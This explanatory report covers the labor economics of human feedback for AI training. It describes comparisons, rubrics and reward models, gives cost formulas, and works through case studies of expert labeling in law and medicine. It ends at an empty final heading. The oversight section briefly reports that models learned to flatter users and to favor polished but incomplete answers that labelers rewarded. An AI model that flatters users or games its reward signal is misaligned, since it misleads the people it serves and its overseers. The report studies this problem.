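# The labor economics of human feedback for long and expert tasks

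## What is human feedback, and who produces it?

Human feedback consists of judgments, corrections and example answers that people supply and AI developers use to train or test their models. Developers need it because a large language model first learns by predicting what comes next in raw text, which gives it plenty of knowledge but does not teach it to answer a question and stop. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this early stage. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in later stages, called post-training, where they use human feedback to shape its behavior.

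A labeler is anyone paid to give human feedback, regardless of job title. Generalist labelers need no professional training in the subject they judge, while expert labelers do, such as lawyers who review contracts or doctors who review medical advice. Developers can hire labelers themselves, but many buy from a vendor, a company that recruits and manages labelers and sells their work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists several sources of expert labelers, including laid-off professionals, writers short of work, people with full-time jobs who label in their off-hours, and people with new advanced degrees who face a bad job market. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (2026) reports that journalists also do this work, including some who have worked on Meta's models.

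### Example answers, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest kind of human feedback a developer can buy is an example answer. A labeler writes the response the model should have given, and the developer trains the model to reproduce it word by word. Early post-training relied heavily on such answers. They matter less now because, by Lambert's account, models became better than people at writing ordinary answers within a year or two of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Developers still want human answers to tasks that models get wrong. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a report based on interviews with more than 30 workers, found that some labelers also write out every step they took to reach the answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

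A comparison is a judgment of which of two outputs for the same task is better. The labeler usually marks it on a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Comparisons became the standard form of feedback because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. However, a comparison is only a relative judgment, so the preferred summary of a contract may still contain errors if the other summary has worse ones.

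Most comparisons go into a reward model, a model trained on human judgments to score new outputs in place of people. The usual version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each output a score *r* and assumes that

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If outputs A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores one point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labelers' verdicts. The developer can then generate any number of new outputs with the language model, score them with the reward model, and reinforce those that score high. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred output relative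 to the rejected one, and uses a frozen copy of the original model to limit how far the trained model drifts from it.

A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria for scoring a single output. The handbook that *ARISE-RL* (2026), a project on training AI agents, gave to its rubric writers required every item to be one independently checkable statement with an explicit condition for passing. For a summary of a long supply contract, a lawyer might write something like this (the contract is invented):

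| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that either party can end the contract on 90 days' notice | 5 |
| States the cap on the supplier's liability and the exceptions to it | 5 |
| Gives the date on which the contract renews automatically | 3 |
| Runs to no more than 500 words | 1 |
| Mentions an obligation that the contract does not contain | −2 |

A summary that gets everything right except the liability cap earns 9 of 14 points, or 64%. If it also includes a made-up obligation, the score falls to 50%. Real rubrics are longer. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) describes one from a medical test that OpenAI released, for a question about an unresponsive neighbor. The answer earns credit for advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for 16 other things.

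Once the lawyer has written the rubric, another model can apply it. The language model writes several summaries, the scoring model marks each criterion as met or missed, and training makes higher-scoring summaries more likely. The lawyer's one rubric can be used to grade thousands of attempts, which is a large part of its economic appeal. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which studies both comparisons and rubrics, describes them as the two dominant forms of supervision for post-training where no automatic check exists.

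The wording of the criteria matters a good deal for what the model learns. *Rubricon* (2026) tested this with a system that has models draft and refine rubrics. It trained the same small model twice on 1,204 medical prompts, changing only the source of the machine-written rubrics. Although machines wrote the training rubrics, the test used rubrics written by human experts to grade both versions on 500 new prompts. The version trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored higher at every point measured. The same scoring model did the grading in training and in the test, so it is unclear whether a human expert would have seen the same gap.

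### From the order to the training data

Suppose a developer notices that its model drops important clauses when summarizing long commercial contracts. The developer decides to buy comparisons and rubrics from lawyers.

The developer and a vendor first agree on the work. Mercor, a vendor that describes its process publicly, starts with a proposal covering the mix of data, the volume and what the client wants to improve. It then picks experts from its pool based on their interviews, work history and education, and shows the client their profiles before work begins. The developer may have to wait for labelers. Lambert writes that vendors are short of suitable people, favor customers with big budgets or famous names, and schedule labelers in high-demand fields weeks ahead, much as AI labs schedule computing jobs.

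The next step is to write the instructions, which can be an intricate document. Mercor's *write great instructions* recommends explaining why the project exists, then giving numbered steps, examples of good and bad submissions with reasons, and a rubric for the reviewers who will grade the labelers' work. It also recommends keeping a log of clarifications, since new edge cases keep appearing. For the contract summaries, for instance, somebody has to decide whether a summary may skip a clause that merely repeats the governing statute. If the instructions don't settle this, two competent lawyers can label the same pair differently without either being wrong.

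Then the developer's current model produces the summaries. Comparisons work best on outputs from the model in training, or a closely related one, because each model has its own patterns of error. As the model changes, older comparisons become less useful, so those bought last year are a poor substitute for new ones. Example answers stay useful longer because they do not depend on what the model would have written.

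The lawyer now reads the contract and both summaries, and records a verdict. A rubric project involves more work. One worker Dzieza interviewed joined hundreds of others in inventing prompts, writing the ideal response to each, and then writing the criteria that defined it. Each task took several hours. The labelers on her project did not know whose model they were training. Managers called the buyer "the client", and this confidentiality is standard in the trade. Some projects accept only prompts on which the client's model fails, which workers call "stumpers".

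The label is then checked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends planting items with known answers among the real ones and flagging labelers who miss too many. It also recommends collecting several labels per item and combining them, by majority vote or by a statistical method that estimates how reliable each labeler is. Other projects have people review the labelers' work. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), which produced detailed descriptions of videos, a reviewer earned a bonus for fixing a labeler's mistakes, the labeler lost a bonus, and an auditor checked random samples of the reviewer's work. All of these checks cost more for the contracts. A planted item, for example, needs a known answer, and another lawyer has to spend an afternoon producing it.

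Lambert describes a typical contract for comparisons, in which the vendor delivers a batch each week for six weeks. The developer throws away much of the early data while both sides correct the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Inexperienced teams may not get that far, and some of the data developers buy is never used in a finished model. If the lawyer's verdict is kept, it becomes one row in a file, containing a contract, two summaries of it and a mark beside the preferred one. The row usually doesn't record any doubts the lawyer had. Even where labelers grade the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, as in early work at Anthropic, training may reduce the answer to A or B.

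### Why length and expertise raise the price

A judgment costs roughly the labeler's time multiplied by their hourly rate, plus recruitment, training and review. Longer material takes more time to judge. The lawyer can check a single statement in the summary by looking up one clause, but has to know the whole contract to find out what the summary left out, and reading a 30,000-word contract once at 250 words a minute takes two hours. Records of AI agents at work are also slow to judge. For *OSReward* (2026), a test built from such records, labelers replayed each record step by step and wrote down their reasons. Three people judged every record independently, and senior researchers settled the disagreements. The work took about 800 hours, and the labelers were computer science graduate students who had first spent time learning the applications.

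Expertise raises the hourly rate, because a developer has to offer a lawyer or doctor enough to compete with other uses of their evening. Bianet reports rates of $150 an hour and higher. Task length raises the number of hours, and the two effects multiply, so a task that takes ten times as long, done by someone paid five times as much per hour, costs fifty times as much per label.

In some fields, developers can avoid this expense by having a computer check the work. It can test whether code compiles, or compare a solution to a mathematics problem with the correct answer when one is known. A program can also check simple constraints, such as the 500-word limit in the rubric above, but it can't establish that a summary covers everything a particular client needs to know. Dzieza and Field write that no universal test exists for whether a legal brief or a consultant's analysis is good, because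 that depends on the audience and the purpose. Some long tasks that require expertise can still be checked automatically, as when a set of tests is run on a large program written by experts. The availability of automatic checks is a large part of why models improved at programming sooner than at law.

### How demand moved from generalists to experts

Large-scale paid labeling began with pictures. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, thousands of people earned pennies for marking images of cats and dogs, and the self-driving car industry later paid workers to draw boxes around stop signs. After ChatGPT launched in 2022, the work shifted to rating chatbot answers. At first, fluent readers could do much of it. As the chatbots improved, raters had to know more, and training on ratings alone produced models that sounded expert but were still unreliable.

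One sign of the change came in early 2024, when, according to Dzieza and Field, the vendor Scale AI asked Mercor, then a small staffing firm, for 1,200 software engineers. Developers then succeeded with automatically checked code and mathematics, which led them to look for something similar in other professions, and rubrics were the nearest substitute. Rubric writers told the reporters that a single rubric can take ten hours or more, and industry sources said that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for one training run. Vendors have an interest in making demand sound large, and developers publish little that would confirm such figures, but demand is clearly growing.

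By 2026 the orders included whole simulated workplaces. Some are simplified copies of commercial software in which a model practices clicking through a task. Others are fictional companies. Dzieza describes teams of bankers, lawyers and consultants who role-play a firm and produce a hundred or more documents for it, such as the files of a mining company considering a move into data centers. A second team uses the files to devise tasks that the model fails, then writes the rubrics and ideal answers. Generalist work has also continued. In late 2025, roughly 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos on a single project for Meta.

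### Oversight and the wrong label

Oversight is people's ability to tell good AI work from bad and to act on the difference. In post-training, people exercise it through labels, and the training process has no access to what a labeler meant or would have said with more time. Suppose one summary of a contract reads smoothly but omits a clause that lets the customer leave if the supplier changes owners, while another includes the clause but reads badly. A lawyer in a hurry prefers the smooth one, and the reward model's score for it goes up. A single mistake like this does little harm, but if most of the lawyers hurry at the same point, the reward model learns to favor polish over completeness, and the language model learns to write smooth summaries that leave things out. If the lawyers write rubrics instead, one who overlooks the clause writes no criterion for it, and the scoring model then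 takes no marks off summaries that omit it.

Models have picked up simpler faults from labelers. Those trained on crude ratings learned to tell users that they had made an excellent point, which is easier to learn than checking facts against reliable sources. Lambert lists several other preferences that models pick up from labelers, including long answers, certain formatting and a good opening. Developers can detect and correct for length fairly easily, but flattery is harder because labelers are themselves susceptible to it and few instruction documents mention it.

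An undetected error is a wrong label that passes every check and enters the training or test data. Paying for more labels averages out random errors, but it only reinforces errors that labelers share. Errors in test data also mislead the developer, because a model that has learned the labelers' mistake scores well for repeating it and so appears to have improved.

Finding the source of an error also takes expert time. In *APTER* (2026), a training method built on expert criteria, experts examine cases where their verdict differs from the scoring model's. They decide whether the answer was bad, the scoring model misjudged it, the rubric was flawed, or the criteria behind the rubric need changing. Each problem needs a different fix. Because the review covers only disagreements, it misses any clause that both the expert and the scoring model overlook.

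## What does one judgment cost when the text is long or the subject is expert?

Besides the labelers' time and the review of their work, a developer who buys judgments from a vendor pays for the vendor's own share and for labels that nobody ends up using. One formula combines these costs:

C = k · w · t · (1 + r) / ((1 − g) · y)

C is the cost of one usable judgment on one item, such as a pair of contract summaries. The number of labelers who independently judge the same item is k. Each earns w dollars an hour and spends t hours on the item, including reading time. Review increases the labor cost by a fraction r. The vendor's gross margin, g, is the share of its revenue left after direct costs, and y is the share of finished work that the developer accepts.

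The division by (1 − g) is easy to get wrong because gross margin is a share of the price, not a markup on what the labelers earn. A vendor with a gross margin of one-third keeps a third of what the developer pays. The other two-thirds has to cover the labor, so the price is one and a half times the labor bill. The division by y works the same way: if the developer keeps nine verdicts out of ten, it has to buy about 1.11 verdicts for each one it keeps.

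Here are two invented cases. In both, review adds 20%, the vendor's margin is one-third and the developer accepts 90% of the work.

| | Short general text | Long expert text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgments (k) | 1 | 3 |
| Hourly pay (w) | $20 | $125 |
| Time per judgment (t) | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Pay for judging | $0.67 | $187.50 |
| With review | $0.80 | $225 |
| At the vendor's price | $1.20 | $337.50 |
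| Per usable verdict | $1.33 | $375 |

The expert verdict costs 281 times as much because it requires three times as many judgments, each judgment takes 15 times as long, and hourly pay is 6.25 times as high (3 × 15 × 6.25 = 281.25). Review, margin and rejected work don't affect the ratio because they are the same in both columns. Time is the largest factor, although hourly pay gets more attention.

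With these values, overheads bring the developer's cost to exactly $2 for every $1 paid to labelers. Doubling labelers' pay therefore gives a rough commercial price.

A developer can reduce the $375 cost most by having fewer experts judge each item or by having them judge it less carefully. Using one expert instead of three saves $250, and halving the time per judgment saves $187.50. Doing without the vendor saves $125, but the developer would then have to find and manage the experts itself. Dropping review saves $62.50.

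The formula leaves out fixed costs such as recruitment, training and writing the instructions, which the developer has to spread over the whole order. A $20,000 setup adds $20 to each of 1,000 verdicts but only $2 to each of 10,000. The formula also treats the acceptance rate y as constant, whereas Lambert's account of developers throwing away much of the early data suggests that acceptance starts low. At 50% acceptance, the expert verdict costs $675. The formula also assumes that labelers get paid for rejected work. If they don't, having 10% of their work rejected cuts their effective rate from $125 to $112.50.

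### Judging summaries of whole books

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually detailed costs for judging very long text. The researchers had five language models summarize each of 26 new novels and hired 14 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork to judge whether the summaries were true to the books. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 90,000 words.

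GPT-4 first split each summary into claims, about 24 on average. A reader then marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave a reason, and quoted the book where possible. The reader also commented on the summary as a whole, including anything important it left out.

Each reader received $200 for the five summaries of one book and took about 11 hours. That is $18 an hour, or $40 and 2.2 hours per summary. Each summary contained about two dozen claims. Averaged over all 3,158 claims, checking one took five and a half minutes and cost $1.65. In pay alone, that is slightly more than the cost of the hypothetical generalist's entire judgment.

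The claims were slow to check because no single sentence in the text could settle many of them. About half of the false claims that Kim and colleagues analyzed required indirect reasoning to refute. Checking a claim about a character's motive, for instance, might depend on events in several chapters. Readers reported that broad claims about theme or style were the hardest to document, even when they knew at once whether the claim was true. One reader could have cited 20 or 30 passages for a single broad claim.

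These figures don't include the time spent reading the book. The researchers recruited people who had already read it for pleasure, because paying them to read it for the project would have been too expensive and slow. At 250 words a minute, the average book takes about six hours to read, which would add roughly $110 at the same $18 an hour. Divided among five summaries, that is $22 each, which would raise the pay per summary from $40 to $62.

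The increase is fairly small only because five summaries share one reading. More generally, if reading a document takes R hours and each judgment then takes j hours, a labeler who judges n outputs about it spends

t = R/n + j

hours on each. With six hours of reading and 2.2 hours of judging, a single summary would cost about $150 in pay, five would cost $62 each, and 20 would cost about $46 each. A developer therefore has good reason to order many judgments about the same document. The drawback is that the data then covers fewer documents, and a reader who misunderstands the plot can get all 20 verdicts wrong in the same way.

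Suppose a developer bought these judgments commercially, with three paid readers per summary and the overheads from the worked cases. Three readers at $62 each cost $186, and overheads double that to about $372. Three experts at $125 an hour, each working for half an hour, would cost almost exactly the same. Judging a novel takes no professional qualification, so length alone can make a judgment as expensive as expertise does.

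Length can also reduce the share of work that is usable. If a careful reader gets each claim right 98% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, only about 62% of 24-claim summaries will have no mistakes. A developer that accepted only flawless work would pay nearly 50% more per accepted summary than one that accepted 90% of summaries. In practice it would probably correct the mistakes instead, which still requires someone to find them.

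The study's total of $5,200 covers 26 payments of $200 and excludes Upwork's fees, the electronic copies of the books and the researchers' own time. With that money, Kim and colleagues could rank five models from early 2024. About 90% of the claims in the best model's summaries were faithful, compared with about 70% for the worst. They considered $40 a summary prohibitively expensive for routine use while developing a model. A developer might want such a check after every training run, and would have to pay for it again each time the summaries changed.

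### Doctors: half an hour or one minute

The half hour in the expert case is realistic for medicine. In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built training and test data at a Chinese healthcare technology company. For the test data, licensed physicians with at least five years of practice compared two answers to a medical question and checked them against a rubric written for that question. Each item took about 30 minutes and paid $4, or $8 an hour.

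Two physicians judged each item independently, and a third, more senior physician settled disagreements. If the first two each received $4 per item, the 795 items in the test cost about $6,400 in pay and took 795 hours, not counting the third physician's work. At $125 an hour, the same hours would cost nearly $100,000.

The cost per judgment depends heavily on what counts as one judgment. The test contains 5,505 comparisons on single criteria, such as whether one answer covers a particular warning better than the other. There are about seven per item, so a physician's verdict on each criterion cost around 58 cents. A buyer who needs only an overall preference still pays the full $4, because the physician has to read both answers either way.

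The team used models to write the rubrics and judge the answers for its training set of nearly 52,000 questions, while medical professionals corrected batches of 500. Even at $8 an hour, the team did not have physicians judge the whole set. At half an hour per question, judging each one once would have taken about 26,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work for one physician.

In *BANTMEDQA*, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) paid doctors to work on much shorter texts. They collected health questions that people in Bangladesh had posted in public Facebook groups. The questions averaged 33 words and the doctors' answers averaged 32. A doctor earned 20 taka for writing an answer, which took two or three minutes. Two other doctors each earned 5 taka for judging whether the answer was acceptable, which took about a minute.

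The researchers kept an answer only if both raters approved it, and 1,804 of 2,000 passed, so y was 0.902, almost the same as in the worked cases. Each answer and its two ratings cost 30 taka, so each kept answer cost 33 taka, or about 28 cents at 120 taka to the dollar. A single rating cost about 4 cents.

Both projects needed qualified doctors, but a doctor spent 30 times as long on a *ProMedical* item as on one of these ratings. A doctor can often see quickly whether a short answer about a rash is reasonable, so an expert subject does not by itself make a judgment slow. Much of the expense comes from also having the doctor study two long answers and check every criterion.

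The two teams also defended the pay they offered with different comparisons. Geng and colleagues described $4 as well above market rates for text annotation, which compares physicians with labelers in general. Ahmed and colleagues used the pay of a newly recruited government doctor, about 346 taka an hour. Writing answers paid more than that, at 400 to 600 taka an hour, but rating paid less, at about 300. The government comparison is more informative because it shows roughly what the doctors could earn in their own profession.

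### Lawyers: many quick checks per item

The legal projects show how the cost of a series of cheap checks adds up. *KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had models draft questions about Korean statutes and asked law graduates and students to correct and rate them. Each person received 100,000 won (about $75, or 94 cents per task) for revising 20 items and rating 60 others.

But each item needed one person to revise it and three to rate it. At 80 tasks per person, the 280 items that reached this stage would need 14 people and $1,050 in pay. Only 226 items made it into the finished test, so the pay comes to about $4.65 per finished item, five times the pay for a single task. This assumes every item went through all four tasks. Some items beyond repair may have dropped out sooner, which would make the true figure a little lower.

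When payment is fixed, the buyer knows the cost per item, but the hourly rate depends on an estimate of how long the work takes. Lee and colleagues estimated that the 80 tasks took two and a half hours, or less than two minutes each, which works out to about $30 an hour. If an expert needed four minutes to read a scenario and compare the answer with the statutes, the rate would be about $14.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, published hours as well as pay. Their test examines whether models ask for missing facts before giving legal advice, and they built it from 432 Chinese civil court rulings. Two experts with master's degrees in law worked 49 hours each at $15 an hour, for a total of $1,470. Dividing the hours by the amount of work gives a price for each task:

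| Work by the two legal experts | Hours | Items | Pay per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether students' requests for advice left out key facts | 30 | 800 requests | $0.56 |
| Writing example consultations | 14 | 72 consultations | $2.92 |
| Checking and correcting case data and two consultations per case | 24 | 432 cases | $0.83 |
| Judging model outputs, with both experts judging each one | 10 | 300 outputs | $0.50 |
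| Preparing test questions and judging a simulated client's replies | 20 | 288 replies | $1.04 |

Writing a consultation cost five times as much as checking whether one was complete. The law and non-law students who wrote the 800 requests earned $7 an hour and spent about six minutes on each.

The experts had an average of three minutes and 20 seconds per case to compare the extracted facts with the ruling, check that one consultation was complete and the other wasn't, and remove personal details. The factual section of each ruling alone was 500 to 2,000 tokens long. An 83-cent check may be enough to find obvious mistakes, but it is hardly comparable to a half-hour expert judgment. Published costs are often low because the tasks are short as well as because wages are low.

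### How much location changes the price

To separate the effect of wages from that of task length, we can put each project's hourly pay into the expert case and hold everything else fixed. Three half-hour judgments take an hour and a half of labor, and the overheads double the cost, so the price is three times the hourly rate.

| Labelers | Hourly pay | Price of the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Bangladesh, writing and rating combined | about $3 to $4 | about $9 to $11 |
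| Physicians working for the Chinese healthcare company | $8 | $24 |
| Legal experts in China | $15 | $45 |
| Law graduates and students in Korea | about $30 | about $90 |
| Experts at the rate assumed above | $125 | $375 |

The highest price is more than 30 times the lowest. Location probably explains much of this gap, but the groups also differ in seniority and the work they did, and research projects may not pay what a commercial buyer would. Bianet's reports of $150 an hour and more suggest $125 is a reasonable figure for the expensive end of the market.

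A developer can't always take advantage of the lower rates. Someone trained in Chinese civil law can't replace a New York lawyer when the task is to judge whether a summary of a New York contract leaves out an important clause. Medical knowledge is easier to use across borders, since much of physiology and drug safety is the same everywhere, but treatment guidelines, available drugs and the way patients describe symptoms vary between countries. Many of the questions in *BANTMEDQA* mixed Bangla and English, often with the Bangla written in Roman letters, so doctors elsewhere would have struggled to read them.

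Where the work can move to another country, the savings are large enough to change how a developer organizes it. For the price of one $375 verdict, the developer could buy more than 15 at the Chinese physicians' rate. Or it could buy the same number of verdicts and give each physician several hours instead of half an hour. Whether either option produces better labels depends on whether the physicians know the standard that the model's users will apply, and the developer can't tell that from the wage.

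### What published prices leave out

All of these prices are closer to labelers' pay than to what a developer would pay a vendor. Research teams usually design the task, write the instructions, answer questions and combine the verdicts themselves. A vendor charges for much of that work, but a university covers it through salaries, which are seldom reported with the annotation budget. None of the five projects reports a separate cost for recruitment.

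The reported costs are incomplete or unclear in different ways. Zhang and colleagues hired their experts through a professional annotation service, but it is unclear whether the experts received $15 an hour or the service charged that amount. In *KoBLEX*, the 94 cents per task excludes discarded items, so the cost per surviving item has to be calculated separately. It also excludes the computing costs of an earlier stage, in which models cut 3,035 drafts to 816. The $4 in *ProMedical* covers one physician's work on one item, but not the additional judgment when two physicians disagreed.

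A more complete figure comes from *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language-technology researchers describe the people who label their data. Twelve people, from master's students to professors, read research papers averaging 17 pages and recorded 26 kinds of information about each annotation task. At least two people worked on every paper, and a third settled any disagreements they couldn't resolve through discussion.

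They valued this work at about €6,300, using standard German rates for academic staff. It produced reliable data on 41 papers, at about €154 per paper. They dropped 20 of the original 61, mostly because the annotation in them was too complicated or because readers could not agree on how many separate tasks a paper contained. If all 61 had been usable for the same money, each would have cost €103. The €154 figure excludes vendor margin and recruitment costs, since the labelers were colleagues and mostly coauthors. But it includes the discarded work and counts expert time at roughly its full salary cost, and it is much closer to the $375 case than to the few dollars per item in the other expert projects.

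The group then used a model to extract the same information from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025, covering 2,667 annotation tasks. In the extracted data, papers reported the number of labeled items for 86% of tasks and gave some account of the labelers' expertise for 86.5%, but mentioned training for only 18.7%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues list pay among the details that papers substantially underreport, so readers can often learn how many items a team labeled and roughly who labeled them, but not what the work cost.

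Papers that use people to evaluate a model omit pay, recruitment and training details more often than papers that create a dataset. This makes the price of oversight harder to estimate, because evaluating model outputs is closer to what developers buy. Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021, then leveled off after the field's main conferences introduced a responsible research checklist in 2022. The timing doesn't show that the checklist caused the slowdown, and similar guidance had appeared at another conference in 2021.

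The true reporting rates may be lower still. The researchers found papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", which favors teams that consider their annotation important enough to mention there. Teams that paid badly are also probably less likely to publish the rate, so the wages in the table above may be higher than what researchers in the same countries typically pay for this kind of work.

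## Do comparisons or rubrics give more for an expert's hour?

The time per judgment, which the cost formula takes as given, depends partly on whether the developer asks the expert for comparisons or rubric scores. In *JudgmentBench*, released in May 2026, the same group of lawyers made both kinds of judgment on the same legal tasks.

### Fifty-one lawyers, two methods

The 30 tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company, and resemble the work of large American law firms. One is to identify which provisions of a services agreement a change of control would trigger. To get a correct order of quality that depended on neither comparisons nor rubrics, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each task at three levels, telling it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, such as precision, completeness and depth of analysis.

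The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at large firms and took part pro bono. The data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40 and typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level. On some tasks the lawyer scored all three answers with a rubric that legal experts had written beforehand. On others the lawyer compared the answers in all three pairs, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

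| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| Cost of that time at $125 an hour | $4.00 | $9.85 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |

The win rate is the share of individual pairs in which the lawyer preferred the higher-level answer or gave it more points, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%, so a single comparison is a modest guide to which answer is higher-level, and a pair of rubric scores is barely better than guessing.

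The rank correlation measures how closely the order from all the lawyers' pooled judgments on a task matches the intended order. It is 1 if the three levels come out in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighboring levels swap places, and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders average 0. Pooled comparisons therefore came close to the intended order on most tasks, while pooled rubric scores did little better than chance.

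Pooling helps comparisons so much because individual mistakes partly cancel out. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If each is right 67% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. At the median time per comparison, one verdict costs $4 and 17 cost $68.

Extra rubric scores don't help in the same way, because every lawyer applies the same criteria. If those criteria miss the difference between two answers, averaging more scores won't reveal it. The researchers found that, on individual criteria, answers from different levels received the same points about three-quarters of the time. Better rubrics might have distinguished the answers more often. The intended order also comes only from instructions given to a model, and an answer written to be "excellent" may not be stronger on the points that the rubric's author considered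 essential.

The median times also make both methods look cheaper than they were, because a developer pays for the total time. The lawyers spent 242 hours in all, excluding 56 judgments with recorded times over half an hour. That averages 4.8 minutes per judgment across both methods, or about $10. The first judgment on a task probably took much longer than the next two, since the lawyer had to read the task and any documents first. By the third comparison, the lawyer had already seen all three answers.

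### How much of the advantage is length?

The better answers in *JudgmentBench* were also longer. Choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who chose based only on length would have appeared to judge quality very well.

To test for this, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They kept the excellent answer in each pair and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. The excellent answers won 70.3% of these comparisons originally and 43.7% after the change.

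The researchers split the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Solving for the two unknowns gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the advantage above chance is associated with length. This assumes that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered. The second assumption is doubtful, because a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis. The 66% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 94%.

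With length balanced, the model implies a win rate of 57%. A majority of 17 independent lawyers would then be right about 72% of the time instead of 93%. The 57% is not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores, although the two figures cover different sets of pairs and the researchers didn't run the length test on rubrics. If lawyers do favor length for its own sake, pooling their verdicts doesn't correct that shared error and makes it look like a consensus.

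Comparisons may therefore be fast partly because experts take shortcuts. The slower half of the work matched the intended order 70.8% of the time, against 64.9% for the faster half. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience matched it only 55.7% of the time, the lowest rate of any group. They may have been worse at the task or less impressed by long answers. The data can't separate these explanations, though the difference matters to a developer that pays extra for seniority.

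Two minutes is also very quick for a comparison of professional work. *JudgmentBench* instructed lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on any judgment and allowed them to skim long documents. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, asked much more of its experts. They compared deliverables such as spreadsheets and slide decks, consulted up to 17 reference files and wrote detailed reasons for their choices.

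Those comparisons took over an hour each on average. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, puts the time at 109 minutes, which would cost $227 at $125 an hour. That is 57 times the price of the median legal comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks. If experts made each one separately, testing a single model would cost about $450,000 at this rate. Even with this much time, two experts agreed on only 71% of verdicts.

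### Rubrics written and tested by clinicians

The strongest economic case for rubrics comes from medicine. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, April 2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for Hyperscribe, which turns recordings of medical appointments into entries in the patient's chart. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study.

A clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from versions of the system, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote the rubric's weighted criteria, in some cases by editing a prefilled draft. A scoring model used the rubric to score each of the two notes three times. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

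The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, and a little over half passed this test. The work took 919 hours, or 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, including the time spent on rubrics that failed. At $100 an hour, each accepted rubric would cost $29.50. However, the team used only 1,646 of the accepted rubrics, two for each of 823 cases, which raises the cost to about $56 per rubric used.

OpenAI's o3 model also wrote one rubric for each case, at about two cents apiece. Shah and colleagues didn't run the validation test on these rubrics, so nobody checked whether they could tell a good note from a bad one. Instead, they checked whether the rubrics ranked notes as the clinicians' rubrics did. For each of seven versions of Hyperscribe, they ranked ten notes per case and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put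 in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.42 means that 71% of pairs are in the same order.

| Versions of Hyperscribe | Two clinicians' rubrics (median tau) | A clinician's and a model's rubric (median tau) |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

On the last three versions, the two-cent rubrics agreed with a clinician's rubric at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. This is partly a ceiling effect, since the median score rose from about 84% to about 95% and at least a quarter of the notes scored 100%. With most notes close to the maximum, tiny differences decided their ranks, and the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other less.

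Shah and colleagues attribute the rest to improvement in the model's rubrics, because agreement between those rubrics and the clinicians' rubrics rose slightly even as the ranking became harder. This is hard to accept, since o3 appears to have written each rubric once and only the notes changed between versions. The newer notes may have differed more in ways that affect scores on both kinds of rubric.

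Two rubrics can also produce similar rankings while checking different things, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. If all ten notes record a patient's allergy, a rubric that never mentions allergies ranks them just as well as one that does. The omission matters if a later version of the system leaves out the allergy, because the score won't drop.

Other tests have been less favorable to model-written rubrics. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 difficult comparisons, many of them chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Models judged these pairs about 27 percentage points more accurately with human-written rubrics than with their own. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics for health questions missed the fine-grained clinical criteria in the human ones. Rubrics may be easier to write for Hyperscribe's task because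 much of what a note should contain is already in the transcript.

### How many uses pay for a rubric?

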